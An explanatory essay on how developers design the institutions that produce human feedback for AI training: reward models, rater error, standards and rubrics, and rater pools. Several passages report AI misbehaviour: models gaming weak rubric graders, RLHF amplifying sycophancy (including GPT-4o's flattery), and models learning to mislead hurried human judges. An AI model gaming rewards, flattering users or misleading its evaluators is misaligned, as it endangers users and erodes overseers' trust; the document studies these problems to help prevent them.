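# Designing the institutions that produce human feedback for AI training

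## How human judgements become a training reward

Developers train AI systems such as chatbots in stages. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any passage but makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large pretrained model completing a sentence about the US president in 2006 with the right name, then adding stray facts about gambling law and calendars. Developers next fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. People then compare the model's outputs, and further training makes outputs like the preferred ones more likely. The classic form of this last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where reinforcement learning means training by reward instead of by example. OpenAI established the method in 2022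 with InstructGPT, and the success of ChatGPT made it famous. It appeals to developers because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and most people find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

A developer, often through a contractor, recruits and pays people to judge model outputs for training, gives them instructions, checks some of their work and turns their judgements into numbers. These people are *raters*, and the written instructions, principles or rubric they have to apply are the *standard*. The whole arrangement is an institution, and its *designer* is whoever sets the rules, usually a team at the developer.

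### One comparison, followed through

A hypothetical developer wants its assistant to give better answers to health questions. It buys 10,000 *comparisons*, each a judgement about which of two answers to the same question is better. Three raters judge every pair at $2 a judgement, so the bill is $60,000. That is cheap compared with Lambert's example of a smaller vendor contract, which runs to about $500,000. He puts a single piece of human preference data in 2026 at around $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt.

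One person who takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore knee. The assistant generates two answers. Answer A is a warm, confident yes, with advice to take the tablets with food. In answer B, which is stiffer, the assistant warns that ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril and strain the kidneys, and suggests asking a pharmacist about alternatives. A rater reads both, consults the standard and picks B.

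The dataset now holds the question, the two answers and the choice. Even when raters mark how strongly they prefer one answer, developers commonly reduce the mark to a winner and a loser, and the rater's reasons are lost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) that shares its title with Lambert's book, gives a real example in which a user asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. The other answered Cyril Ramaphosa, but cautioned that political positions change and recommended checking recent sources. The user preferred the second answer. It may have won because it was right, because it was longer, or because the caveat sounded responsible, but the label would be the same in each case.

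Ten thousand choices cannot cover every answer the assistant might give, so the developer fits a *reward model*, which predicts a score for any output to any prompt. This is usually a language model too, with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects scores to choices. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, then

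P(rater prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b − a)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores B at 1.5 and A at 0.4, the difference is 1.1, e^(−1.1) is about 0.333, and the predicted chance that a rater picks B is 1/1.333, or 75%. Equal scores give 50%. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

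Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Each adjustment is proportional to the error in the model's prediction. If the model gave B a 75% chance and the rater picks B, the error is 25%, and the gap between the two scores widens slightly. If the rater picks A instead, the error is 75%, so the adjustment is three times as large and in the opposite direction.

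Finally, the developer updates the assistant itself. The assistant generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. If this goes too far, the assistant learns to give answers that exploit the reward model's weaknesses without being any better. Developers therefore maximise the reward minus a penalty for straying from the starting model, as Liu and colleagues set out. No person reads most of the answers at this stage; they are scored by a reward model trained on 30,000 paid judgements. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, the best known, skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons, which remain the source of information about what counts as better.

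### What other signals leave to people

Human comparisons are now one of several training signals. In mathematics and programming, developers automatically check whether an answer matches the known solution or whether code passes its unit tests, which compare its results on fixed inputs with the expected ones. Lambert estimates that comparisons by AI raters, which do the job of human raters, cost less than a cent each. More recently, rubric rewards have spread to tasks with no checkable answer. A rubric splits quality into separate criteria, an AI judge marks an output on each, and a formula combines the marks into a reward.

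One developer may use all of these at once. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a language model of that name, lists rule-based checkers for logic and code, AI verifiers for science and mathematics, and a judge that compares open-ended answers with a fixed reference. It also lists a rubric judge that marks whether a research report satisfies each criterion fully, partially or not at all.

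People still have a good deal to do. An automatic check can establish that an answer is correct, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that it does not determine what else to reward (style, length, consistency) or by how much. People also write rubrics. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes training on complex instructions with expert-written criteria instead of programmatic checks. Lambert recommends that newcomers try AI feedback first, but he expects larger operations to bring in human data eventually, and he cites work in which people label the hard cases while AI raters label most of the data. The mix of human and AI feedback behind the leading models is not public.

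Rubrics do not remove the problem of a faulty signal. The experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on rubric scores from weak AI graders. The training reward kept rising while scores from a panel of three stronger judges levelled off, and the pattern recurred on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. Using stronger graders did not fully solve the problem. Judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. That disagreement is hard to blame on careless grading and suggests a problem with the written criteria.

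### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Some of the labels on the 10,000 health comparisons will be wrong because of *random error*, meaning mistakes that differ from rater to rater. One rater may skim a paragraph, while another is at the end of a long shift. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, lists fatigue and distraction among the reasons a choice may not reveal a preference at all. If each rater independently picks the better answer 75% of the time, the majority of three raters will be right 84.4% of the time. That is the sum of the chance that all three are right (0.75³, or 42.2%) and the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.75² × 0.25, also 42.2%). With eleven raters, the majority would be right 96.6% of the time.

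*Systematic error* consists of mistakes that raters share. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs resemble the ibuprofen question, with one answer that is fluent, reassuring and wrong in a way most lay readers will miss, and that answer fools each rater 80% of the time. Pooling makes the labels on those pairs worse, because a single rater is right 20% of the time and a majority of three only 10.4% of the time.

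| Raters per pair | Cost | Majority right, ordinary pairs | Majority right, pairs with the flaw | Majority right, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | 75.0% | 20.0% | 69.5% |
| 3 | $60,000 | 84.4% | 10.4% | 77.0% |
| 5 | $100,000 | 89.6% | 5.8% | 81.3% |
| 11 | $220,000 | 96.6% | 1.2% | 87.0% |
| No limit | No limit | approaches 100% | approaches 0% | approaches 90% |

Adding raters makes the majority almost always right on the ordinary pairs and almost always wrong on the others, so its accuracy never rises above 90%. Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that raters' ordinary mistakes are independent, and people with similar training who work from the same instructions will share some of those too.

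Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is high in noise and low in bias, while AI feedback is the reverse. That may well hold as a comparison, but it does not show that human raters have little bias overall. Lambert's own list of known biases in preference data includes favoring long answers, certain formatting, strong openings and agreement with the user.

### What training does with a shared mistake

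Wrong labels can teach a reward model to favour a flaw. In the majority labels from the example, the better answer wins 84.4% of the time on ordinary pairs, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a score gap of about 1.7 in its favour. On pairs with the persuasive flaw, the worse answer wins 89.6% of the time, a gap of about 2.2 in favour of the flaw. If the reward model can detect the confident, reassuring style that the flawed answers share, it will reward that style more strongly on such questions than it rewards quality elsewhere.

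Updating the assistant then multiplies the effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the exact solution to the penalised objective. The ideal trained model multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr), where *r* is the reward and β measures how hard training optimises, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose the assistant at first gives the confident wrong answer to 10% of questions like the ibuprofen one. With the reward gap above, that share rises to 49% when β = 1 and 89% when β = 2, even though neither the developer nor the raters meant to promote dangerous advice.

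Their general result is that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when, among the starting model's own answers, it correlates with high reward (strictly, with the exponential weight just described). Optimisation therefore cannot increase a behaviour that the starting model never shows. It enlarges a bias already in the reward rather than creating one, so in preference-based training the place to look for the source is the raters' choices. The theorem concerns an idealised optimum that real training only approximates, but in experiments they found that such reward gaps were common and that behaviour drifted in every configuration they considered.

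The behaviour they had in mind is sycophancy, endorsing a user's false belief. In a well-known case from April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so flattering that it replied with admiration when a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. Lambert notes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when it gives too much weight to support and too little to accuracy.

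The example has so far held the flaw's success rate at 80%, but training can raise it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. After RLHF, human approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points across three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. In one of the question-answering set-ups, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The models had 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the judges were in a hurry, so the size of the effect may not carry over to today's systems. The direction of the effect is what one would expect when a model is trained on a signal that contains human blind spots.

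### Five jobs

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), treats the resulting task as mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people with their own limits and interests still produce a good collective result. The rules have to cover five jobs, and every feedback institution handles all five in some way, even when it hasn't planned for them.

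Someone writes the standard for judging answers, deciding, for example, whether a reassuring tone counts in an answer's favour or whether a missed drug interaction is enough to fail it. Raters apply the standard, and an *auditor* checks their work, for instance by mixing in *golden questions*, which are unmarked tasks with known answers. An *aggregation rule* turns several judgements into one label, ranking or reward; the majority vote above is the simplest. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) observe in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that fitting one reward model to the choices of people who differ already combines their preferences, in an opaque way, so a designer who picks no rule is still using one. An *adjudicator*, who may be one person or a panel, has the authority to settle disputed cases.

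Each job offers a different way to handle the ibuprofen pair. The standard could tell raters to look up interactions before judging. Pharmacists could do the rating, or raters could get tools that help them judge what they could not assess unaided, an approach researchers call scalable oversight. Golden questions could include confident wrong answers, and a rule could give more weight to raters who catch them. A physician could adjudicate if the pair were sent to one. Sending only the pairs on which raters disagree would not ensure that, because in the example the three raters split on only 48% of the pairs with the persuasive flaw, compared with 56% of the ordinary pairs.

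## Who writes the standard that raters apply

One sentence in the standard can change which answer raters choose in the ibuprofen pair. Most will pick the stiff but correct answer B if they have to look up drug interactions before they judge, but many will pick the warm, confident one if they are told only to choose the more helpful answer. The designer therefore has to decide whose idea of a good answer the standard uses. It could be the developer's, the public's, the raters' own or that of professionals in the field.

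The table gives rough costs for these options for the hypothetical 10,000 health comparisons, assuming that each pair responds to a different question and that physicians are paid $160 an hour and survey participants $20 an hour.

| Who decides | Procedure | Cost of the standard | What raters work from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Staff draft and approve one document | Staff time, spread over every subject the model covers | General principles and examples |
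| Professionals | A physician spends 15 minutes writing criteria for each question | $400,000 | A checklist for each question |
| Public | 1,000 people spend an hour each judging sample answers, and staff turn the results into rules | $20,000 plus the analysis | General rules with some evidence of support |
| Raters | Each applies a personal idea of quality | Nothing | The question "which is better?" |

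### The developer's own document

OpenAI published the first version of its standard, the Model Spec, in 2024, and said it intended researchers and AI trainers working on RLHF to use the document as guidelines. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and a broad group from different departments approves the final wording. A small set of hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb, applies to every user. The rest are mostly defaults. Under the October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), users can lift some defaults only by asking explicitly, and others through context. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the default against swearing, so a rater who marks the response down for swearing has misapplied the standard.

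OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the current version, dated 29 October 2026. It now groups the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Infobae reported in *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) that OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed rules on style, because the right style depends on the user's language, culture and tastes.

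Such revisions affect data that a developer already owns. If raters chose an answer in 2025 because it followed a style rule that OpenAI has since retired, a model trained on that comparison still learns the rule. OpenAI had already revised the Spec on 18 August, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). A developer that changes its standard this often needs to store the version number with each label.

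Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (2026). Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that it runs to 84 pages and is written primarily for Claude. OpenAI, by contrast, writes the Spec mainly for people. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the constitution to rank responses and to produce synthetic training data. Anthropic published its first constitution in May 2023, but Claude struggled to apply those guidelines to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026). The new text keeps a few absolute prohibitions but otherwise explains Anthropic's reasons at length, which Anthropic expects will make Claude more likely to adopt good values.

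One document of either kind covers every subject at almost no cost per judgement, but neither kind gives a rater much help with a question about lisinopril. OpenAI acknowledges that the public Spec leaves out some internal policy distinctions, so its raters may well have more detailed instructions. It also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it.

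### Rubrics from professionals

OpenAI asked physicians to write the criteria for HealthBench, its set of health conversations. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the project involved 262 physicians across 60 countries and 5,000 conversations. The physicians wrote 48,562 distinct criteria. Each criterion adds points for something a good answer should contain or subtracts points for something it should avoid.

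A physician's rubric for the ibuprofen question might give 8 points for warning that the drug can weaken lisinopril and strain the kidneys, 4 for suggesting a pharmacist or an alternative painkiller, and 3 for telling the user not to stop lisinopril without advice. It might deduct 8 for calling the combination safe. Answer B scores 12 of the 15 available points and answer A scores −8. A rater who has never heard of lisinopril can use the rubric to label the pair correctly, because the physician has already made the medical judgments.

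When OpenAI had physicians mark the same answers against some of the criteria, they did not always agree on whether an answer met one. Its AI grader matched their marks about as well as a typical physician did, which supports using an AI grader. But the physicians' disagreement means that some criteria leave room for professional judgement even when professionals wrote them.

The physicians' rubrics revealed weaknesses that a single average would hide. The survey reports that leading models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, yet their worst-case performance was a third lower. It found that they remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing context. The main drawback of such rubrics is that somebody has to write one for every question. They also contain choices that medical training does not settle, such as how much worry is worth causing to prevent a rare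 complication.

### Asking the public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tried public drafting in 2023 in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans used Polis, an online platform, to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The organisers turned the popular statements into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic then trained a small model on the public constitution. That model did about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on the company's constitution, and it showed less social bias.

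OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a different procedure. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. They ranked four answers to each prompt by their own preference and explained their choices. They did not have to read the Spec. OpenAI gave the Spec to a reasoning model, had it rank the same answers, and looked for differences between the two sets of rankings. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Disagreement clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

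The 80% figure is weaker support for the Spec than it seems. The ranking model had earlier training on human preferences, and OpenAI says this probably influenced how it interpreted the document. Its rankings might have matched the public's preferences fairly often without the Spec, and running the model without it would show how much the text contributes.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) summarises how OpenAI responded to the gaps. OpenAI clarified that the model may write persuasive political content for a broad audience, whichever politician, party or campaign it concerns. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular people, which OpenAI refused because of the risk of mass individual targeting. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults, and OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed the change until it had better safeguards. There is a reasonable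 case for both decisions, since participants judged single answers and had no reason to think about the effect of millions of them. But OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the rankings and made the final decision without taking its proposed wording back to the participants, so the public had only an advisory role.

Public input can also produce rubrics for individual questions. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), the same pool of participants rated criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset held 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, some of them incompatible. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asks, and another is to include relevant Islamic context.

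Somebody still has to choose how to weigh those criteria. Hitzig and colleagues multiply a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, its weight is 5 × 2 = 10. If one participant writes a criterion that nobody else sees and rates it 10, its weight is also 10 × 1 = 10. A different formula could give that participant much less influence, so the formula is a kind of voting rule.

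### Leaving it to the raters

The cheapest option is to write no standard and ask people which answer they prefer. This makes sense when the developer wants to learn what people prefer, such as how formal an assistant should sound. It can also pick up qualities that no drafter thought to list. It is a poor choice for the ibuprofen question, because people can like an answer without knowing whether it is safe.

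A designer also can't assume that people's stated reasons capture their preferences. In a follow-up study with 982 participants, Hitzig and colleagues compared new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individual raters preferred the answer that scored higher on the crowd's criteria a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among raters, since the scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. The answers were also hard to tell apart because they were rewrites of a single popular answer. Even so, a developer that trains on unguided choices rewards some things that raters did not mention, or did not notice, when asked for their reasons.

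### Filling the gaps

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, give a general reason why no standard can be complete. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), they compare a reward function with an employment contract. Contracts always have gaps because an employer cannot foresee every situation, some foreseeable situations are too expensive to write down, and others involve facts that a court could not check.

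Their example is a job carrying boxes across a room with a vase in the way. A robot that earns reward only for moving boxes will knock the vase over if that is quicker. A human worker walks round it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because the worker knows the ordinary norms and how an employer or a court would fill the gap. On this view, a longer list of instructions helps only up to a point, because the robot still lacks the institutions that supply the missing terms. Economists who study contracts add that somebody must have the right to decide what the contract leaves open, and that this right gives its holder power.

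Human raters can often fill small gaps in a standard with ordinary norms. Gaps on specialist questions are harder to fill. Suppose another user takes lisinopril, has been vomiting for two days and asks whether to take today's tablet. The raters have only the physician's rubric for the ibuprofen question. In answer C, the assistant tells the user to keep taking the tablets as prescribed and drink plenty of water. In answer D, the assistant explains that the drug can harm the kidneys when someone is dehydrated, says that some clinicians advise pausing it until the person is eating and drinking normally, and tells the user to phone a pharmacist before the next dose.

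One rater applies the criterion about not stopping lisinopril and picks C, while another decides that the criterion exists to protect the patient and picks D. Both readings are sensible, and medical advice on pausing such drugs varies. A general document would not settle the disagreement either. On a page for builders of medical assistants, phosseini writes that under an earlier Model Spec, the model should respond to a user who felt dizzy by giving general information about possible causes and recommending a health professional. Either C or D could fit that guidance with a few words added.

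The designer should decide in advance who rules on cases like this. It could be the physician who wrote the rubric, a senior clinician or the rater. If somebody records the ruling, other raters can follow it. If the designer names nobody, the majority vote decides, and two lay raters can set the developer's policy on kidney injury without knowing it.

OpenAI partly accepts that capable models will soon fill such gaps themselves. It once told models to show their working before answering hard calculations, and it now considers the advice unnecessary because models learn the habit through reinforcement learning. It argues, however, that mathematics has objective criteria of success, while people disagree about what "helpful and safe" should mean, and intelligence alone does not determine which trade-off to make. In the vomiting question, better medical knowledge would narrow the disagreement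 over lisinopril, but somebody would still have to choose how cautious the assistant should be.

### Different readings of the same clause

People can also disagree about what a clause means when it covers the case. OpenAI gives the example of a clause in its Model Spec that says the model "should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum". Readers can take "generally" to allow few exceptions or many. OpenAI also warns that different models given the same Spec may rank answers differently.

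In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured how consistently a panel of language models judged 5,000 scenarios, taken from real chatbot conversations, against written principles. They tested two remedies for inconsistency, both borrowed from law. One was to rewrite ambiguous rules, as an agency revises a regulation. The other was to tell the panel how to interpret the rules, as courts follow accepted methods of reading a law. Each made the panel's judgements significantly more consistent. The size of the gain may not carry over to human raters, and a panel can also agree on a reading that the drafter never intended.

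In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicting clauses by writing scenarios that force a choice between two legitimate values and giving them to twelve leading models. The models' behaviour diverged substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios. When three AI judges checked answers against OpenAI's Spec, they agreed only moderately on which ones complied. Before paying any raters, a designer can use this method to test a draft standard by giving it to several readers, finding the cases they disagree on and rewriting the clauses responsible.

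### How much detail to write

OpenAI's practical test for a good rule is whether one reader can take a realistic prompt and write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule. More detail usually helps a rule pass, but it costs money and takes discretion away from raters who know more than the drafter.

The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that precise rules cost more to write and broad principles cost more to apply, so precise rules are worth writing when the same situation comes up often. Suppose a pharmacist charges $1,200 to write a rule on painkillers and blood-pressure drugs, and the rule lets lay raters paid $2 a judgement do as well as pharmacists paid $10. Each judgement then costs $8 less, so the rule pays for itself after 150 judgements. If the 1,000 difficult pairs in the health dataset all concerned those drugs and each pair were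 judged three times, the rule would save $24,000 in raters' pay. Asking the pharmacist directly is cheaper for a drug combination that appears only twice.

Adding criteria to a rubric does not always add information. Hitzig and colleagues compared rubrics of about 15 criteria per prompt with shorter versions of at most four, chosen for high ratings and compatibility. The two versions predicted raters' choices almost equally well and ordered about 90% of pairs the same way. However, those prompts concerned contested values. On a drug question, a limit of four may exclude a criterion that would prevent an injury. The researchers also warn that the short version often reflects the views of the dominant groups among their participants.

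Examples of hard cases can make a principle more precise without a rule for every situation. OpenAI says it looks for prompts near an important decision boundary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples in the October revision, so a reader learns little about difficult cases. For health raters, the vomiting question would be a more useful example than a question about whether to swallow bleach.

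The right amount of detail also depends on who is rating. Lay raters need a rule they can follow without medical knowledge. A physician doing the same task may do better with a principle and permission to depart from it if they explain why in writing. The designer can then use the explanation to find out whether the physician spotted an exception or just dislikes the principle.

### When raters agree and the answers are still poor

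Raters can agree closely even when the standard they apply is bad. Suppose a developer gives health raters four criteria worth one point each: the answer responds directly, sounds friendly, includes practical advice on taking the medicine and mentions relevant interactions. The confident ibuprofen answer scores 3 and the correct one scores 1, so every careful rater gets the same totals and picks the wrong answer. An auditor will not catch the mistake with golden questions if the answers to those questions came from the same rubric.

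One way to catch a flawed rubric is to show some of the answer pairs to pharmacists without the rubric and ask which answer they would want a patient to receive. If raters using the rubric agree with one another but the pharmacists consistently choose the other answer, the criteria are probably the cause. The rubric-reward experiments described earlier produced this kind of split. A split doesn't prove the rubric wrong, because judges without one may prefer a more pleasant style, so an expert has to read the answers and find out why the two groups disagree.

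Padding is another symptom. Hitzig and colleagues point out that a full score on their longer rubrics would require an overly long answer, so training a model to earn every point encourages such answers. The ibuprofen rubric is simple to fix once somebody notices the problem. Raising the interaction criterion from 1 point to 5 gives the correct answer 5 points against 3, without changing the raters or how carefully they work.

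## Who does the judging

How much detail a standard needs depends on who will apply it. Designers can hire general contract workers or credentialled experts, collect votes from the product's users, survey a representative sample of the public, or use AI raters. They can also combine these pools.

| Pool | Rough cost | Judges well | Known weaknesses | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General contract workers | About $15 an hour in the US | Clarity, tone, obedience to instructions | Miss specialist errors; tire | Outsourcing firms and crowdwork platforms |
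| Credentialled experts | $50 an hour and up | Correctness in their own field | Scarce; often disagree with one another | Talent brokers, often after an automated interview |
| The product's users | Almost nothing per vote | Whether the answer met their need | Self-selected; reward agreeable answers | Buttons inside the product |
| Representative public | About $20 an hour, plus sampling | Contested values | Lack specialist knowledge | Survey panels |
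| AI raters | Under a cent per comparison | Explicit criteria, in bulk | Sensitive to order, length and format | The developer picks a model and writes its instructions |

Users know what they wanted from an answer but often cannot tell whether it is safe. OpenAI linked the flattery in a GPT-4o update partly to users' thumbs-up votes. A representative sample of the public avoids the bias of counting only people who bother to vote. Its members know no more than users do about subjects such as pharmacology, so it is most useful for contested questions like those OpenAI put to the public in 2025.

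### The market for raters

TIME reported that about a year before ChatGPT's launch, Kenyan workers at the outsourcing company Sama spent months classifying hate speech and descriptions of sexual abuse for OpenAI, for less than $2 an hour. American data workers earn more, but their pay is often still low. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 of them by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found a median wage of $15 an hour.

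Specialists now form a separate and better-paid part of the market. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026), OpenAI works with Handshake AI to pay 3,000 to 4,000 specialists at least $50 an hour. The specialists write simulated work tasks for hundreds of occupations, from soil science to commercial flying. Handshake reviews each submission twice, and OpenAI reviews it once more. Nieman Lab found journalists, some with over a decade of experience, doing similar paid work on Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI.

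The firms that supply these people have grown quickly. Bianet, a Turkish news site, puts the annualised revenue of one broker, Mercor, at roughly $2 billion in June 2026, up from $760 million four months earlier. An AI avatar interviews applicants by video and assesses both their answers and their speech, including filler words and pace. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. That rate shows that the firm is selective, but not that the people it accepts are good raters. An interview that rewards fluent speech could favour people who are easily impressed by fluent answers.

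### Project Lily

OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and judge possible replies, according to *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an investigation published by the technology site 404 Media on 14 September. International Business Times Australia's summary of the investigation, *Inside Project Lily*, says that the firm Crossing Hurdles recruits some of them and Mercor handles the payments.

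A reviewer chooses a task from a dashboard and reads a user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation. Some tasks come with a summary of the user's earlier chats, which may mention where the person lives. The reviewer writes down what the user was asking for, then critiques several replies and rates them from one to seven. Writing down the request first makes the reviewer commit to one reading of it before comparing replies, and leaves a record that an auditor can check.

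The guides call for replies that are helpful, accurate, natural and "appropriately warm". They also tell reviewers to discourage flattery and any pretence of human experience. For example, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, ChatGPT may say that it found some information but may not begin a sentence with "as a chef". The article also reports that reviewers do not grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, which seems to conflict with a guide that calls for accurate help. If the article is right, Lily reviewers could judge the tone of the two ibuprofen answers well but could easily approve the dangerous one.

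One contractor said the work pays more than $50 an hour but is repetitive, and that the guidelines change often and sometimes contradict one another. Two careful reviewers can then disagree because they learned different versions of the guidelines.

Before a conversation reaches a reviewer, OpenAI runs it through Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information such as names and phone numbers. Reviewers also do not see usernames. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous private references, especially in short texts. A rare illness and the name of a small town might be enough to identify someone. The guides tell reviewers to escalate tasks that contain personal information, but reviewers can do this only after they have seen it.

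By default, the setting that permits this review is on for OpenAI's Free, Plus and Pro users and off for business accounts. Opting out does not apply to earlier conversations. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human reviewers, but only for conversations from users who have opted in.

Much of the account rests on leaked material. Cox saw instruction guides, Slack channels, real prompts and the rating system. The pay figure and the complaints about guidelines come from a single reviewer, who is based in North America according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*. OpenAI confirmed that it filters conversations before contractors see them and that the filter makes mistakes. After publication, it pointed 404 Media to a help page saying that people may review content to improve its models. In the coverage, OpenAI does not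 confirm the number of reviewers, their pay or the rating scale, and The Insider notes that the documents do not name the model being trained.

### How raters' backgrounds change the model

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022 on the judgements of roughly 40 contractors. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi and that most were aged 25 to 34, which probably describes this early group. In 2024 a team led by Hannah Rose Kirk published PRISM, which collected feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries and recorded who they were. But Jha points out in *Whose Gold?* (2026) that the team gave each conversation to only one participant, so the data cannot show how two groups would judge the same answer.

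In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts, then fine-tuned seven models on the ratings of one group at a time. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Models trained on women's ratings gave answers that scored about 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than those from models trained on men's ratings. Training on White participants' ratings led to scores almost 5 points higher on emotional awareness than training on Black participants' ratings.

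In both comparisons, the stricter group's ratings produced the better-scoring model, but this doesn't show that the stricter group was right. The scores came from an AI model, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time, and its scores may reflect one group's idea of what counts as toxic. People within each group also disagreed a lot. Their agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Replacing a two-way rating with a five-point scale lowered toxicity by a further 4.4 points, so the form of the question mattered about as much as the raters' gender.

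Background can matter much less on other subjects. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose the better action in a series of scenarios, with ten people judging each scenario. The rate at which raters favoured actions expressing a given trait was similar across demographic groups. Ali and colleagues had picked a subject on which one would expect groups to differ.

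A culturally diverse pool of raters also needs varied answers to choose from. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents a dataset in which 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English and at least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts. The researchers found that a model's default answers to a prompt tend to resemble one another, which makes it hard to learn what different people want. If both answers to a health question tell the user to see a doctor, for example, a rater who would rather have the facts cannot show that preference by choosing one. The researchers therefore generated deliberately contrasting answers for people to compare.

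### What expertise adds

Jha compared crowdworkers with experts using MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. In 2,885 of them, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of those 2,885. They chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885, and in the other differences one group called a tie.

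Chance could explain much of that. Suppose all four raters came from one pool and each independently picked the better answer 82% of the time. Both raters in a pair would sometimes make the same mistake, so the two pairs would name opposite winners on about 9% of the comparisons where each pair agreed. The 9.2% figure therefore does not by itself show that experts and crowdworkers want different things. The experts also disagreed with each other on half of all the comparisons, so a single expert's label is not reliable enough to treat as the correct answer.

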